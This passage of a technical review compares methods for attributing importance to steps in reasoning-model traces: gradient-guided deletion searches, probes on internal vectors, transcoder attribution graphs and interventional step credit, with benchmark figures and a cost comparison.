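| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

Gradients gave the smallest core in nine of the ten cases, but their lead over random order was only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, the lead amounts to about two steps in a prefix of about 60. The exception was Olmo-3 on HARP, where random order gave a smaller core. This may be an error, because the paper's appendix lists that gradient core as 20.1% instead of 26.3%.

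The random baseline is strong, so most of the shortening comes from testing each deletion, whatever the order. A small core is therefore weak evidence of a good ranking. The judge's ranking did worse than random order in all ten cases. Wei and colleagues also found that judges were weak at ranking earlier steps by their importance to each later step. On GSM8K traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the best prompted judge scored 135.8 on their deletion test, compared with 231.0 for AttriCoT.

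Under this baseline, a trace may also have several cores. In the toy trace, the computation and the check both give 12, so the search can delete whichever it tries first but then has to keep the other. The remaining step gets the label "important", although the deleted one would have done as well.

The paper compares its gradients only with two other gradient methods, which gave similar results. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, the core was 27.8% with plain gradients, 29.2% with gradients multiplied by the input and 26.1% with integrated gradients. The paper's results therefore don't show whether gradients find important steps better than attention does. The same test could be run with attention weights, because the procedure needs only a matrix of influences.

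### Changing one step at a time

Nikankin and colleagues also intervened on single steps while leaving the rest of the trace in place. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its internal vectors with an average from other contexts. These interventions had no meaningful effect, in the vast majority of cases, on whether the model could reach the answer. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can usually recover what it needs from other steps.

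Steps in the core thus matter mainly as a group, once most of the other text is gone. As in the other removal experiments, the core need not include the turning point, and the search could probably delete sentence 13 of the base-16 trace. The researchers also tried to sort core steps by function but got no clear result.

### Predicting importance from internal vectors

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. Nikankin and colleagues averaged each step's vectors over its tokens, combined all the layers, and trained a probe to distinguish core steps from those the first stage had left out. There were equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes reached 80% to 84%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most about 60%, even when given the whole prefix.

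A step's vectors can't contain information from later text, so the signal exists before the model writes the steps that will use it. The attention a step receives can be measured only after those later steps are written. The signal also depends on the earlier text. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on HARP, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 57.3% when the model processed each step without its context.

Since the labels come from a search guided by gradients, the probes could have learned to predict the gradient ranking. To check this, the researchers trained new probes on labels from the random-order search. These probes reached accuracies of 75% to 83%, compared with 50% for probes trained on random labels. This rules out the gradient ranking as the main source of the signal. It also suggests that cores are less arbitrary than the toy example implies, because labels that depended mostly on the order of deletion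 would be hard to predict.

Several features of the test make the task easier than finding pivotal steps. The researchers left out the steps of intermediate importance, which were deleted in the second stage. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, these made up about 40% of the prefix. They also appear to have split individual steps rather than whole problems between the training and test sets, so a probe may have seen other steps from the same trace. And they report the best test accuracy from any stage of training, which is slightly optimistic.

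Pivotal steps are also much rarer than core steps. Suppose 2% of all steps were pivotal, close to the rate of consequential steps in Du and colleagues' data. If a probe correctly classified 80% of pivotal steps and 80% of the others, only about one in thirteen of the steps it flagged would be pivotal.

Du and colleagues had this difficulty with their fine-tuned models, which also predict importance from internal vectors. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models rated highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the response's final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were consequential when it was correct. All the traces in Nikankin and colleagues' study were correct.

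A model computes its vectors from the text, so the probes don't show that the text lacks information about importance. A probe on one model's vectors also predicted the labels of a second model's steps about as well as a probe on the second model's own vectors. The signal is therefore available to any of these models that reads the trace. The judge's accuracy may be low partly because, unlike the probes, it was not trained on the labels.

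### Graphs of learned features

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs to detect wrong reasoning steps. The method replaces each feed-forward network in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, a component trained to approximate the network's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as multiplication.

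One method builds an attribution graph for every reasoning step. The nodes are input tokens, active features and possible next tokens, and each edge is an estimate of how much one node contributes to another. The method removes the weakest parts and summarises the rest in numbers such as the count of active features, their average influence, the density of the graph and the betweenness of its nodes. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

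The table gives the percent chance that each method rates a wrong step as more suspect than a correct one. The last column instead gives the share of correct steps that the graph classifier flags when set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| True/false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
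| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but it is specific to the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions scored only 57.0 on GSM8K. The shape of the graph contributed little. On arithmetic, the score fell from 92.5 to 90.9 without density, centrality and similar measures, and to 88.3 without the features' influence and activation.

The researchers also changed the model's computation. In one example, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Using the graph, the researchers found a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature. These interventions show that particular features can cause errors, but two chosen examples don't show how often such repairs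 work.

Detecting a wrong step is a different task from locating a pivotal one. A model may correct a mistake two lines later, leaving the answer unaffected, and a correct calculation may be routine. A plan such as "convert to decimal first" can decide the outcome, although it is neither true nor false. Each of the study's attribution graphs also describes the computation within a single step, so its central nodes are features rather than steps. To rank the steps, an analyst could add up the influence of each earlier step's tokens on the answer, but the study doesn't do this.

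The researchers chose a model that writes short, direct solutions because search and backtracking would make the graphs harder to interpret. They say the method needs too much computation for practical use. Du and colleagues add that the transcoders take a lot of compute to train and only approximate the original model.

### Unlearning a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change the model's parameters instead of the text. To score step $s_n$, they take the text before it, $h_n$, and have the model answer immediately, which gives an answer $a_n$. They then train a copy of the model to make $s_n$ less likely after $h_n$, while keeping its predictions on other traces close to the original's. The interventional step credit is the change in the model's confidence in $a_n$:

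$$c_n = \big|\, \ell_{\text{original}}(a_n \mid h_n) - \ell_{\text{altered}}(a_n \mid h_n) \,\big|$$

where $\ell$ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The text is the same in both measurements and doesn't include the step itself. The idea is that if unlearning the step also changes the answer, the two probably depend on the same internal computation.

The score concerns the answer the model would give before the step, which can differ from its final answer. Just before sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, for instance, the model would probably answer 20, so the score would be of little use in explaining the later change to 19.

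This study directly compares step credit with *ATTNPO*'s attention scores. The researchers took 50 correct traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, deleted growing shares of the lowest-scoring steps, and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy generally stayed higher with step credit, especially when they deleted many steps. With 50 traces, though, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The test also shows only which steps can be deleted from a finished trace without losing the correct answer, and it doesn't cover receiver heads, PageRank or flow.

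Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar whether the model had unlearned high-scoring or low-scoring steps, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference in scores.

In training, step credit had a modest advantage over attention. Models trained with step credit and with *ATTNPO* had the following average results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Step credit: accuracy | Step credit: tokens | *ATTNPO*: accuracy | *ATTNPO*: tokens |
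|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.9% | 3,319 | 61.8% | 3,114 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.9% | 2,491 | 73.1% | 2,922 |

The two training methods also differ in other ways, so the scores may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers replaced unlearning with a simple perturbation modelled on *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, the smaller model reached similar accuracy with somewhat longer responses. Much of the benefit may therefore not require changing any parameters.

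### Cost, access and causal standing

The table compares these methods with an attention graph for a trace of 144 steps.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Causal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention graph | One forward pass | Attention weights | No intervention |
| Gradient graph | One forward pass and about 143 backward passes | Parameters and gradients | Estimates the effect of tiny changes |
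| Search for a core | Five short answers and a perplexity check per attempted deletion, plus the gradient graph if used | Ability to continue edited text, and token probabilities | Tests the removal of groups of steps from finished text |
| Importance probe | One forward pass, after a costly search to label training steps | Internal vectors | Predicts the result of removal without intervening |
| Graph of learned features | One graph per step, after training a transcoder for every layer | Parameters and internal vectors | Estimates contributions in an approximate copy of the model, with a few direct tests |
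| Interventional step credit | About 700 parameter updates, at five per step | Ability to train the model | Tests a change to the parameters with the text fixed |

Among the methods that need no labelled data, an attention graph takes the least computation to build. A trained probe takes about as much computation to run on each new trace, but its training labels come from a search that tests many deletions. A gradient graph needs no labels but takes more computation than an attention graph. An analyst could compare the two on the traces that Bogdan and colleagues have already resampled. None of the studies of gradients, probes, learned features or step credit checks its scores against resampling, so their results can't be compared with the .22 for receiver heads.
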